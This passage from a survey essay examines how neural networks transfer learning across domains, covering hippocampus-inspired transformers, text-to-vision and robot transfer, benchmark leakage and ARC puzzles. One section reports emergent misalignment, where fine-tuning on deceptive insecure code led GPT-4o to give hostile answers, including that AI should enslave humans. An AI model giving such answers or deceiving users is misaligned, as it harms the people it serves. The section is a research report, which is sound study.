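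Training adjusts the weights Wₐ slowly, over many environments, until they capture what the environments have in common. The links in memory form immediately and apply only to the present environment. In a new town, the trained network can therefore predict the café the first time it turns west from the park. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026) explains that the same design can also learn social hierarchies and chains of reasoning such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C".

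Some units in the network came to behave like grid cells and others like place cells, although nobody had programmed them to. The model also implied that place cells keep some of their relation to the grid cells in a new room, rather than rearranging entirely at random. Whittington and colleagues found signs of this in recordings from rodents.

Whittington and two other researchers then discovered a connection with the transformers behind most language models. They describe it in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021). The central operation in a transformer is attention, which retrieves information from earlier in the input. Each earlier item i has a key kᵢ, which is like a label, and a value vᵢ, which is its content. The network compares a query q with all the keys and mixes the values accordingly:

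output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ).

In their modified transformer, the query is the code for the current position, the keys are the codes for earlier positions, and the values are the objects found at those earlier positions. Suppose the visitor has just turned west from the park, and her new position scores 6 against the café's, 2 against the bank's, 2 against the park's and 0 against the school's. The café then gets about 96% of the weight, so the network predicts the café.

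The memory in the Tolman–Eichenbaum Machine works in nearly the same way. It strengthens the connections between units that are active together, as brains do according to a long-standing theory of memory. If the memory stores patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, a cue q retrieves Σ (q · pᵢ)pᵢ, the sum of all the patterns, each weighted by its similarity to the cue. With the scores above, the café would have a weight of only 60%. The machine sharpens the result by repeating the retrieval several times, whereas attention sharpens it in a single step with the exponential function.

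An ordinary transformer doesn't calculate its position from its last position and its last move. Whittington and his co-authors had to add this calculation. The modified transformer developed units like grid cells and place cells, and it performed much better than the original machine.

Engineers developed the transformer to translate languages, without the hippocampus in mind, so its close relation to a theory of the hippocampus is striking. If the theory is even roughly right, one important part of generalising depends on how a system organises information, which software can copy, and not on metabolism or the chemistry of neurons. Chirimuuta's worry about the resources needed to simulate a brain's chemistry wouldn't apply, because the model leaves out nearly all the chemistry.

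The theory may be wrong. Different mechanisms can produce similar patterns of activity, so units that behave like brain cells don't prove that the brain does the same calculation. The models also have an easier task than people do. Their designers label every move and train them on many environments of the same kind, so moving to another such environment is fairly near transfer. Neither model's task requires noticing that a fortress resembles a tumour, the step at which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed without a hint. Neuroscientists can't yet explain in comparable detail what happens in the brain when someone does notice, so they can't say whether that step depends on anything peculiar to living tissue.

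## Does training in one domain help a network in another?

Whittington and colleagues' network moved between environments that its designers had made alike. Experiments can test whether a network can also transfer something it has learned from text to photographs, or from one robot to another. Researchers who study networks have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can start with identical copies of a network, train each copy differently and test them all on the same task.

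The comparison matters more than the score. Suppose that a network learns English, then learns to sort photographs, and sorts 68% of them correctly. Nobody can tell whether English helped without knowing how well the same network does without it. If S(A→B) is a network's score on domain B after training on A and then on B, and S(B) is its score after training on B alone, then

transfer from A to B = S(A→B) − S(B).

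A negative result means the training on A hurt performance on B, which researchers call negative transfer. Both networks need the same examples from B, and the researchers have to take equal care with each. In some experiments the network never trains on B, so researchers compare its scores on B before and after it trains on A.

### From English to photographs

A well-known experiment shows how easily this comparison can go wrong. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, and froze nearly all its weights. They then trained only the parts that feed data in, mark positions, rescale numbers between layers and read out an answer. When the task was classifying small photographs, these parts made up less than a thousandth of the network.

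The frozen text-trained model did about as well as networks trained entirely on the new tasks. Given a protein's sequence of amino acids, it picked the right fold out of 1,195 possibilities 12.7% of the time, compared with 9% for a transformer trained on proteins. A frozen network with random weights scored 9.3% on proteins, and one trained on images scored 7.5%. Lu and colleagues suggested that text was better preparation than images because proteins, like sentences, consist of separate units with a kind of grammar.

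Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found a flaw in this. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for almost every task, close to the point where fully trainable networks break down. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of rates and kept the best one for each network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

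| Network | Operations on lists of numbers | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, trained on English | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Trainable, random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Trainable, trained on English | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing hurt performance, but the last two rows still show some transfer. Training on English helped noticeably with photographs presented one pixel at a time and slightly with digits, but made no clear difference on the other two tasks. The protein result, the most surprising in the original paper, is also the least secure, because Rothermel and colleagues didn't repeat the test and the 9% that Lu and colleagues used for comparison came from someone else's smaller network.

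Later experiments tested which kinds of text help with vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 copies of a language model, each on text from a single source such as law, food, biology or computer code. They then gave every copy the same image-processing component and the same training with pictures, so any difference in visual ability had to come from the text. The copies that did best on questions about space, depth and counting were trained either on code, mathematics and academic writing or on texts about art and food, which often describe visible things. A little descriptive text was enough, whereas adding more text that involved reasoning kept improving results. Han and colleagues also showed that a model can answer some questions about pictures from the wording alone, which complicates these findings.

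*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a way to avoid this complication. Its experiments kept the amount of image data fixed and added up to four times as much text. The networks got steadily better at answering questions about pictures, though this may only have been because they understood the questions better. They also got better at generating images without any text prompt, which better reading can't explain.

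Training in one domain can help a network in another without the reverse being true. When the researchers kept the text fixed and added captioned pictures, language scores fell slightly, perhaps because captions are a poor sample of ordinary writing. Practice at generating images made little difference to either of the other abilities.

Language-trained weights may need some adjustment before they are useful for vision. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) describes a "bridge training" stage in which the network learns to match pictures with random labels. The labels contain no information about the pictures, so the network can't learn from them what a cat looks like. It can only adapt to pictures as a type of data, and the paper reports that this is enough to make the language-trained weights useful.

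These effects are mostly modest, but they are far transfer in the sense used for people. They also fit the computational account, which holds that dissimilar domains share some structure. The models of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich and of Cowsik and colleagues are stronger examples, because they had been trained only on artificial data that contained nothing about the world.

### What practice in mathematics does for other subjects

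Developers train language models heavily on mathematics because a computer can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the models better at anything else. They first examined more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning had usually improved in other subjects too, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions had often got worse at ordinary language tasks. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran their own experiment.

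The researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by fine-tuning, imitating only those of a larger model's solutions that reached the right answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives each copy's average score on three groups of four tests. "Other reasoning" includes science, programming, planning and medicine. "Ordinary language" includes conversation and following instructions.

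| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

The fall from 45.7 to 21.1 is an example of catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for every task, so adjusting them for mathematics can make them worse for conversation. People forget too, but taking a mathematics course doesn't halve their ability to converse. Some of the network's loss may be less serious than it looks. Its score on a test of recognising false statements fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, and a fall that steep suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, in which case the score doesn't show how much knowledge it retained.

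Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model trains on its own attempts. This mostly makes some of what it already does more common, whereas fine-tuning makes it copy another model's writing word for word. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's word probabilities much more. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that mark the steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning also affected many words unrelated to the problem. Their measurements of activity inside the network are less convincing, because the average shift on ordinary language tasks, where the forgetting happened, was nearly the same after fine-tuning (38.2) as after reinforcement learning (36.9).

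Much of the gain on other reasoning came from one planning test, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with either method. The model started as a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so it may have gained a lot on that test just by learning how to present an answer. The average on the other three tests barely changed after fine-tuning on mathematics, from 36.6 to 37.5, but rose to 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

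Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each group of tests, they average the proportional gains, (new score − old score) / old score. They then divide the average for the other subjects by the average for mathematics and multiply by 100. This index can be badly misleading, and the plain scores are a better guide. A third copy of the model, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, improved at mathematics only from 27.7 to 32.3. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, by far the highest of the three, because the planning test inflated the numerator and the small gain in mathematics shrank the denominator.

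### Six subjects compared

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a model on problems from six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a piece of code will do without running it, and answering questions about tables. They trained six of the copies on 3,000 problems from one domain each, then tested every copy on all six domains. They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems. They ran the experiment with a model of 7 billion weights and again with one of 32 billion.

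Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the practice problems came from another domain, but the other three domains improved much only when the problems came from the same domain. One logic test is a puzzle in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues. Three models of the smaller size, which other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less on it. Cheng and colleagues' model, which had practised on such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Similarly, Thorndike and Woodworth's subject W. practised marking verbs, which barely helped with marking other parts of speech.

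Cheng and colleagues suggest that training in other domains improves mathematics scores because the models had already seen huge amounts of mathematics, programming and science during pretraining. On this account, almost any reinforcement learning brings out ability that is already there. They mention experiments in which models from the same family got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. If this explanation is right, a better mathematics score after practice with tables is weak evidence that anything about tables carried over. A stronger experiment would include a copy of the model that received just as much reinforcement learning on tables but with meaningless rewards.

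Another result supports their explanation. With one attempt at each hard competition problem, the smaller model solved more after training than before. With 64 attempts, the original model caught up, so it could already find those answers, only less reliably. On the clue puzzles, the trained models could solve puzzles that the originals couldn't solve in any number of attempts tested. Training seems to have produced a new skill in that case, but the models had practised on the same kind of puzzle.

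The difficulty of the practice problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems, the score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on an easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. The copy trained on all six domains did about as well in each as the specialist for that domain, and sometimes better. Developers who want a general model can therefore avoid much of the need for transfer by training on all the domains at once. This is a good way to build a useful system, but it makes transfer harder to measure.

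### Borrowing another body's experience

Language models can learn from the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so roboticists would gain a lot if one robot could use another's experience. In 2023 a large collaboration pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with more than a million recorded movements. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) used data from nine robot arms to train models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a gripper movement. They didn't align the robots' coordinates, so the same output could make two arms move quite differently. They still found that data from other robots could improve performance.

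The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), one of these models beat the original method in four of five domains where data were scarce, but it didn't beat a model trained on a single robot when that robot had plenty of data. Data from other robots seem to help make up for a shortage of a robot's own data, but they don't seem to be as good.

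Later results have been mixed. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) reports that adding other robots' data often does little better than using the target robot's data alone. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports clear negative transfer among walking robots. When the pooled data included many poor performances, several four-legged robots improved, but two-legged robots, which had few similar bodies in the collection, did much worse than when they trained alone. Pooling did no harm when the data came from expert performances. According to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), nobody really knows what is being transferred, even when pooling works.

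The most impressive success so far involves folding shirts. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general robot model whose developers had recorded plenty of folding on a small two-armed robot and none on a larger, heavier one. When they ran the model on the larger robot, it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. For comparison, they asked ten of their most experienced human operators to fold shirts with the larger robot by remote control. The operators knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the large one, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. (They did somewhat better on a measure that gave credit for partial progress, with 90.9% against 85.6%.)

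The model adapted its movements to the larger robot. Operators of the small robot had usually approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but on the large one the model took hold of it from directly above, which suited the longer arms. Some of the best results also depended on a second model that generated pictures of what each step should look like. The larger robot had plenty of training data for other tasks, so the model could combine what it had learned about the robot and the task, as the human operators did, instead of learning both at once.

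### Learning from human hands

People are the most plentiful source of skilled movement. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues recorded 14 hours of people doing four household jobs while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions so that a robot model could treat a person as one more kind of robot. The researchers then trained two copies of the model on robot data for similar jobs, adding the human recordings for only one copy.

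In one job, the robot had to sort eggs by colour into two cartons. The robot data included eggs being placed in cartons, but not sorted. The copy that learned only from robot data put 57% of the eggs in the right carton, about what chance would produce. The copy that also learned from people put 78% in the right carton. With the human data added, success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table of unfamiliar objects rose less, from 53% to 63%.

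The human recordings helped only models that already had varied robot experience. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of their range of scenes and tasks. The recordings gave no benefit to models trained on none or a quarter, but above that the benefit grew, and the model's internal activity for human hands came to resemble its activity for robot grippers. The researchers interpret this as a shared representation forming. That is plausible, although the benefit and the resemblance appearing together doesn't prove that one caused the other.

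In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a movement carry over from human video to robots. They trained two types of model, one built on a system for images and text and the other on a video generator. They kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. With more human video, both models predicted where a robot's wrist should go with 10% to 20% less error. Their predictions of how the wrist should turn or what the fingers should do didn't consistently improve. In simulated kitchens, success at whole tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. Each of those figures comes from only 240 trials, so chance could account for much of the difference.

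A robot can therefore learn where to reach from people more easily than it can learn how to grip. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because human and robot hands differ too much and software doesn't track fingers accurately enough. This gives some support to Fjelland and Denning, who think some skills depend on having a particular kind of body. But the bodily features that matter here are joints and fingertips, so a robot with a better hand could narrow the gap without being alive.

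Success rates also leave out the work people do to make transfer possible. Domae, Shirai and colleagues reviewed 21 methods or groups of methods for sharing skills between robots in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). Engineers often still have to connect the model to the new robot's controls, adjust how hard it presses on things and make sure that it stops safely. For every method, the main work remaining came at an earlier stage than safe stopping and recovery. If engineers spend weeks adjusting a robot before it succeeds with a skill learned on another, they have done some of the generalising themselves.

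### Bad habits and good ones

Behaviour learned in one domain can also carry over to another. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

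Two comparisons show what had carried over. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally, so fine-tuning on programs wasn't enough to cause the problem. A copy trained on the same flawed code also behaved normally if the users in the examples had asked for flaws, say for a class on computer security. The problem appeared only when the flawed code deceived the user instead of helping, so the model had evidently learned something more general than how to write programs.

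Nobody had defined "harming the user" as a category in the training data, but the network's behaviour changed according to that distinction. This seems to conflict with Roli and colleagues' argument that an algorithm can't go beyond the ontology it starts with. The network had probably learned the distinction much earlier, from the enormous amount of human writing in its pretraining data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the broad misbehaviour affected answers to some questions far more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The narrow training also changed the model's activity in similar ways for the training examples and for the unrelated questions. The last two findings suggest that the training strengthened something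 already present in the network.

Good conduct can carry over too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. In a separate test, where the models faced fictional dilemmas themselves, their rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score as well, but it didn't improve behaviour in separate audits.

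Networks do carry conduct from one domain to another, but developers can't yet reliably predict when. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' result, which concerned particular kinds of training and tests. Transfer was also incomplete in Betley's model, which answered most of the selected questions acceptably.

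### A network that predicted orbits but missed gravity

Success at one task can also hide a failure to learn what would help with the next. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could accurately predict the paths of the planets, but his rules described the shapes of orbits and applied to nothing else. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applied to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that learns to predict orbits learns a general law like Newton's or only rules about orbits like Kepler's.

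They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. It became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a little extra training to predict forces.

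The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for the formula that best fit those predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses. The network seemed to use a different rule of thumb for each sample.

The test was harder than it sounds, however, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which positions alone hardly reveal. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. In principle, a heavy planet makes its sun wobble, but the data rounded positions to about two million kilometres, more than Jupiter moves our own sun. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a model that did recover Newton's law, but that model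 received the masses as input. It would have been fairer to ask the network for each planet's acceleration, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass.

This can't fully explain the failure. In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance, even though the network had plenty of information about distance. In the test on our own solar system, it had also received 1% of the true forces, from which it could have worked out roughly how heavy each planet was. Most likely, predicting the next position never required the network to represent force, so it didn't learn to.

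Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and the networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time. They then gave the networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board position. Different games can lead to the same position, so a network that relies on the position should give the same answer for each. The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1 for this consistency, while a copy not trained on Othello scored 0.708. Four other types of network scored higher with Othello training than without it, but the training made all five types worse at distinguishing different positions.

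The networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same legal moves. Their training rewarded them only for predicting moves, which doesn't require telling such positions apart. This limits the idea that a narrow objective leads to broad concepts. Training on many kinds of data should reduce the problem, because more distinctions then become useful.

### What counts as a different domain?

Broad training also makes it hard to say what a network hasn't already seen. A language model has trained on millions of pages about mathematics and chemistry, including many that apply one to the other. When extra training in mathematics improves its chemistry, that training may have added something new, or it may have made the model better at using chemistry it had learned in pretraining. Huan and colleagues measured the effect of extra training, but their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

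Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the distance between two domains, for a network, depends as much on its earlier training as on the subjects themselves. Their logic puzzles were far from every other domain partly because the models had been trained on so few of them. The same is true of people to some extent, since Gick and Holyoak's fortress story would have meant little to someone who knew nothing about armies.

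*π0.7* acknowledges that its model's training data are so varied that it is hard to quantify how new a test instruction is. A version trained without the most varied part of the robot data was much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Varied data therefore seem to help the model generalise, but they also make it hard to demonstrate that it does.

Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by controlling everything a network has seen, as Vafa and colleagues did with orbits and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did with artificial languages. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes a similar experiment with pictures and words. It used computer-generated scenes, so the researchers could remove a concept from one kind of training and test whether the network learned it from another. The network learned some concepts this way but not others. The networks in such experiments are small and the worlds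 they learn about are simple, so a failure may be weak evidence about a system that has learned from much of what people have written.

A model trained on nearly everything may often not have to transfer very far, because something in its training is close to the task. The same would be true of a very well-read person, and people usually count wide reading as a reason why someone is good at connecting ideas. This is a stronger objection to claims that a machine needs little training than to claims about what it can do once trained.

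## Can AI systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

AI models train on so much data that it may include the questions used to test them. In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores largely reflect such leaked questions, so rising scores are poor evidence of general intelligence.

### Leaked tests

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems taken from real Python software. A model has to fix each problem, and the software's own tests are used to check whether the fix works. The best models eventually solved nearly 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version checked by people. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the Verified version, after its audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This is a strong sign that the solutions were in their training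 data.

The auditors also examined 138 problems that a strong model hadn't solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith count this against the benchmark too, but unlike leaked answers, it makes scores too low, because a model can fix the software and still fail a faulty test.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private commercial code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models solved about 23% of the benchmark's tasks when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to models having seen the older test's solutions in training.

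Researchers also have evidence from other kinds of test that benchmark questions leak into models' training data. One group hid one of the wrong answers in each of a set of multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. Knowing the subject doesn't help a model guess the wording of a particular wrong answer, so the models had probably seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks in all circumstances.

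Selective reporting can also inflate scores. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

All this is a good reason to distrust a high score on an old public test. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that it doesn't show that the ability is missing, just as a broken thermometer doesn't show that a patient is well. They make a prediction instead. If researchers keep renewing their tests and hold the material back from training, machines will fail, because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.)

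Taken literally, this prediction is already false. Almost any long message to a language model is a sequence of tokens nobody has written before, and models usually handle it. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned to predict Hindi although its training data contained no text from any real language. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that is new in kind, not only in wording. This kind of novelty is harder to define, but several tests approximate it.

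### Puzzles with hidden rules

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure intelligence, which he defined as efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares, but this invented example uses a single row, where dots are empty squares, W is a grey wall and the other letters are colours.

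| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | `R . . . W` | `R R R R W` |
| Second example | `. B . W .` | `. B B W .` |
| Test | `. W . . Y` | ? |

"Paint to the right until you reach the wall" fits both examples, but it makes no sense in the test, where the wall is on the left. "Fill the gap between the coloured square and the wall" fits all three rows, so the answer is `. W Y Y Y`. The solver needs very little knowledge, but must prefer the more useful of two rules that fit the examples equally well.

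The final test puzzles are secret, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But hundreds of similar puzzles are public, and developers can train models on those and on imitations of them. A good score therefore shows that a model can find new rules in a familiar kind of puzzle, which is closer to its training than it may seem.

OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of the test in December 2024, at great expense. On the harder second version, people solved about 60% of the puzzles on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest for programs that can run offline. The winning score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen's winning program scored 91.25% on the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).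 The program is now much better at these puzzles than the average person, but Chen entered it in a contest about these puzzles, and the result doesn't show that it can do anything else.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. This is relevant to Jaeger's claim that algorithms need someone to define the problem for them. The designers chose the goals of the games, but the player has to work out what the problem is before solving it. The designers made sure that ordinary people could finish the games, and scores depend partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

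In September 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% in a different setup, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%…* (2026) explains. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% in a special setup of this kind. The best offline program in the contest, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

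A language model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model retains only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how engineers used two settings to improve the memory of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting preserved the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its history when it became too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

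The model's weights were the same in both cases, so much of the original failure was due to forgetting. A person who lost track of their reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but neither setting contains information about a particular game, and it seems fair to count general-purpose memory as part of the system.

The cost of these results is a better criticism. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence. People can work these games out without spending anything like $26,000. But high cost doesn't confirm Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail on new material. They could reply that a game is a confined setting with fixed rules, which they already accept that computers can master. That reply would be consistent with their book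 but would make their prediction much narrower.

### Towers and river crossings

Landgrebe and Smith think an earlier experiment confirmed their prediction. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested a then-new kind of language model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

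The same short procedure works for any number of discs, so a system that could follow it reliably would solve every size. The models did well with a few discs, but with more their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included the procedure. As the puzzles became nearly too hard for them, the models also began to write less reasoning.

Another of the puzzles gives better evidence about transfer. In it, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples of the larger river crossings are rare on the internet. If they are right, the model depended heavily on having seen similar solutions, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect.

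Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out flaws in the experiment. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the scoring still counted the models as wrong. The largest towers required more moves than the models had room to write, since fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote one.

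The mistake about river crossings is embarrassing, and the length limit explains the failures with the tallest towers. But solutions of 1,023 moves and 11 moves would both have fitted within the limit, so the experiment did find a real weakness in the models of early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about later models, especially now that they can write programs and check their work as they go. The best evidence that they can carry out very long chains of exact steps comes from mathematics.

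### Is mathematical insight an algorithm?

Unsolved problems are a good defence against leaked answers, because training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. Mathematics is also a test of Roli and colleagues' view of insight. They argue that even in mathematics, which is very rule-bound, discovery isn't entirely algorithmic search.

Roli and colleagues give the example of a riddle that seems to be about arithmetic but is solved by counting the closed loops in the digits. An 8 has two loops, a 6 has one and a 7 has none, so 867 would give 3. Anyone who treats the digits only as numbers will look for a complicated formula. The solver has to start seeing them as drawings, and Roli and colleagues think this kind of switch is central to creativity.

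Roli and colleagues also cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He compared his work to stumbling around a dark room, bumping into the furniture until he found the light switch, and then moving on to the next dark room. They say each step into a new room is an insight, not a deduction or an induction, and that "the insight itself is not algorithmic".

This describes well how discovery feels, but it doesn't establish that an algorithm couldn't make the same discovery. A very simple program could find every proof that exists in a given formal system. It would generate all possible strings of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one is a valid proof. (This doesn't contradict Church and Turing's result that no algorithm can decide whether every formula is provable, because the program would run for ever if there were no proof to find.)

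Such a program would be useless in practice. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A mathematician must somehow know which ones are worth considering. Roli and colleagues therefore need to show that no algorithm could guide the search well enough, and recent results give evidence about whether one could.

### Two thirds of the zeros

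The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which have no factors except themselves and 1. There is no known simple pattern in where the next prime will come, but mathematicians can predict how many there will be on average. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis is that the true distribution never strays too far from the expected one, as *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains.

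Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself doesn't settle on a value. The places where the function equals zero determine how the primes deviate from their average. Riemann thought it very likely that all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line, where the real part of s is ½.

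In August 2026 Anthropic described an attempt by an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at it. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies worked together for a day and a half. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they showed that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6%, and mathematicians had taken 46 years to raise it from a third.

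Claude (2026) traces the ideas in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* to earlier work. Hugh Montgomery obtained the fraction ⅔ for a related question in 1973, but only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians later showed that the half of his argument about primes didn't need this assumption. The half about zeros still did, because it added up one term for each zero, and a zero off the critical line could make a term negative.

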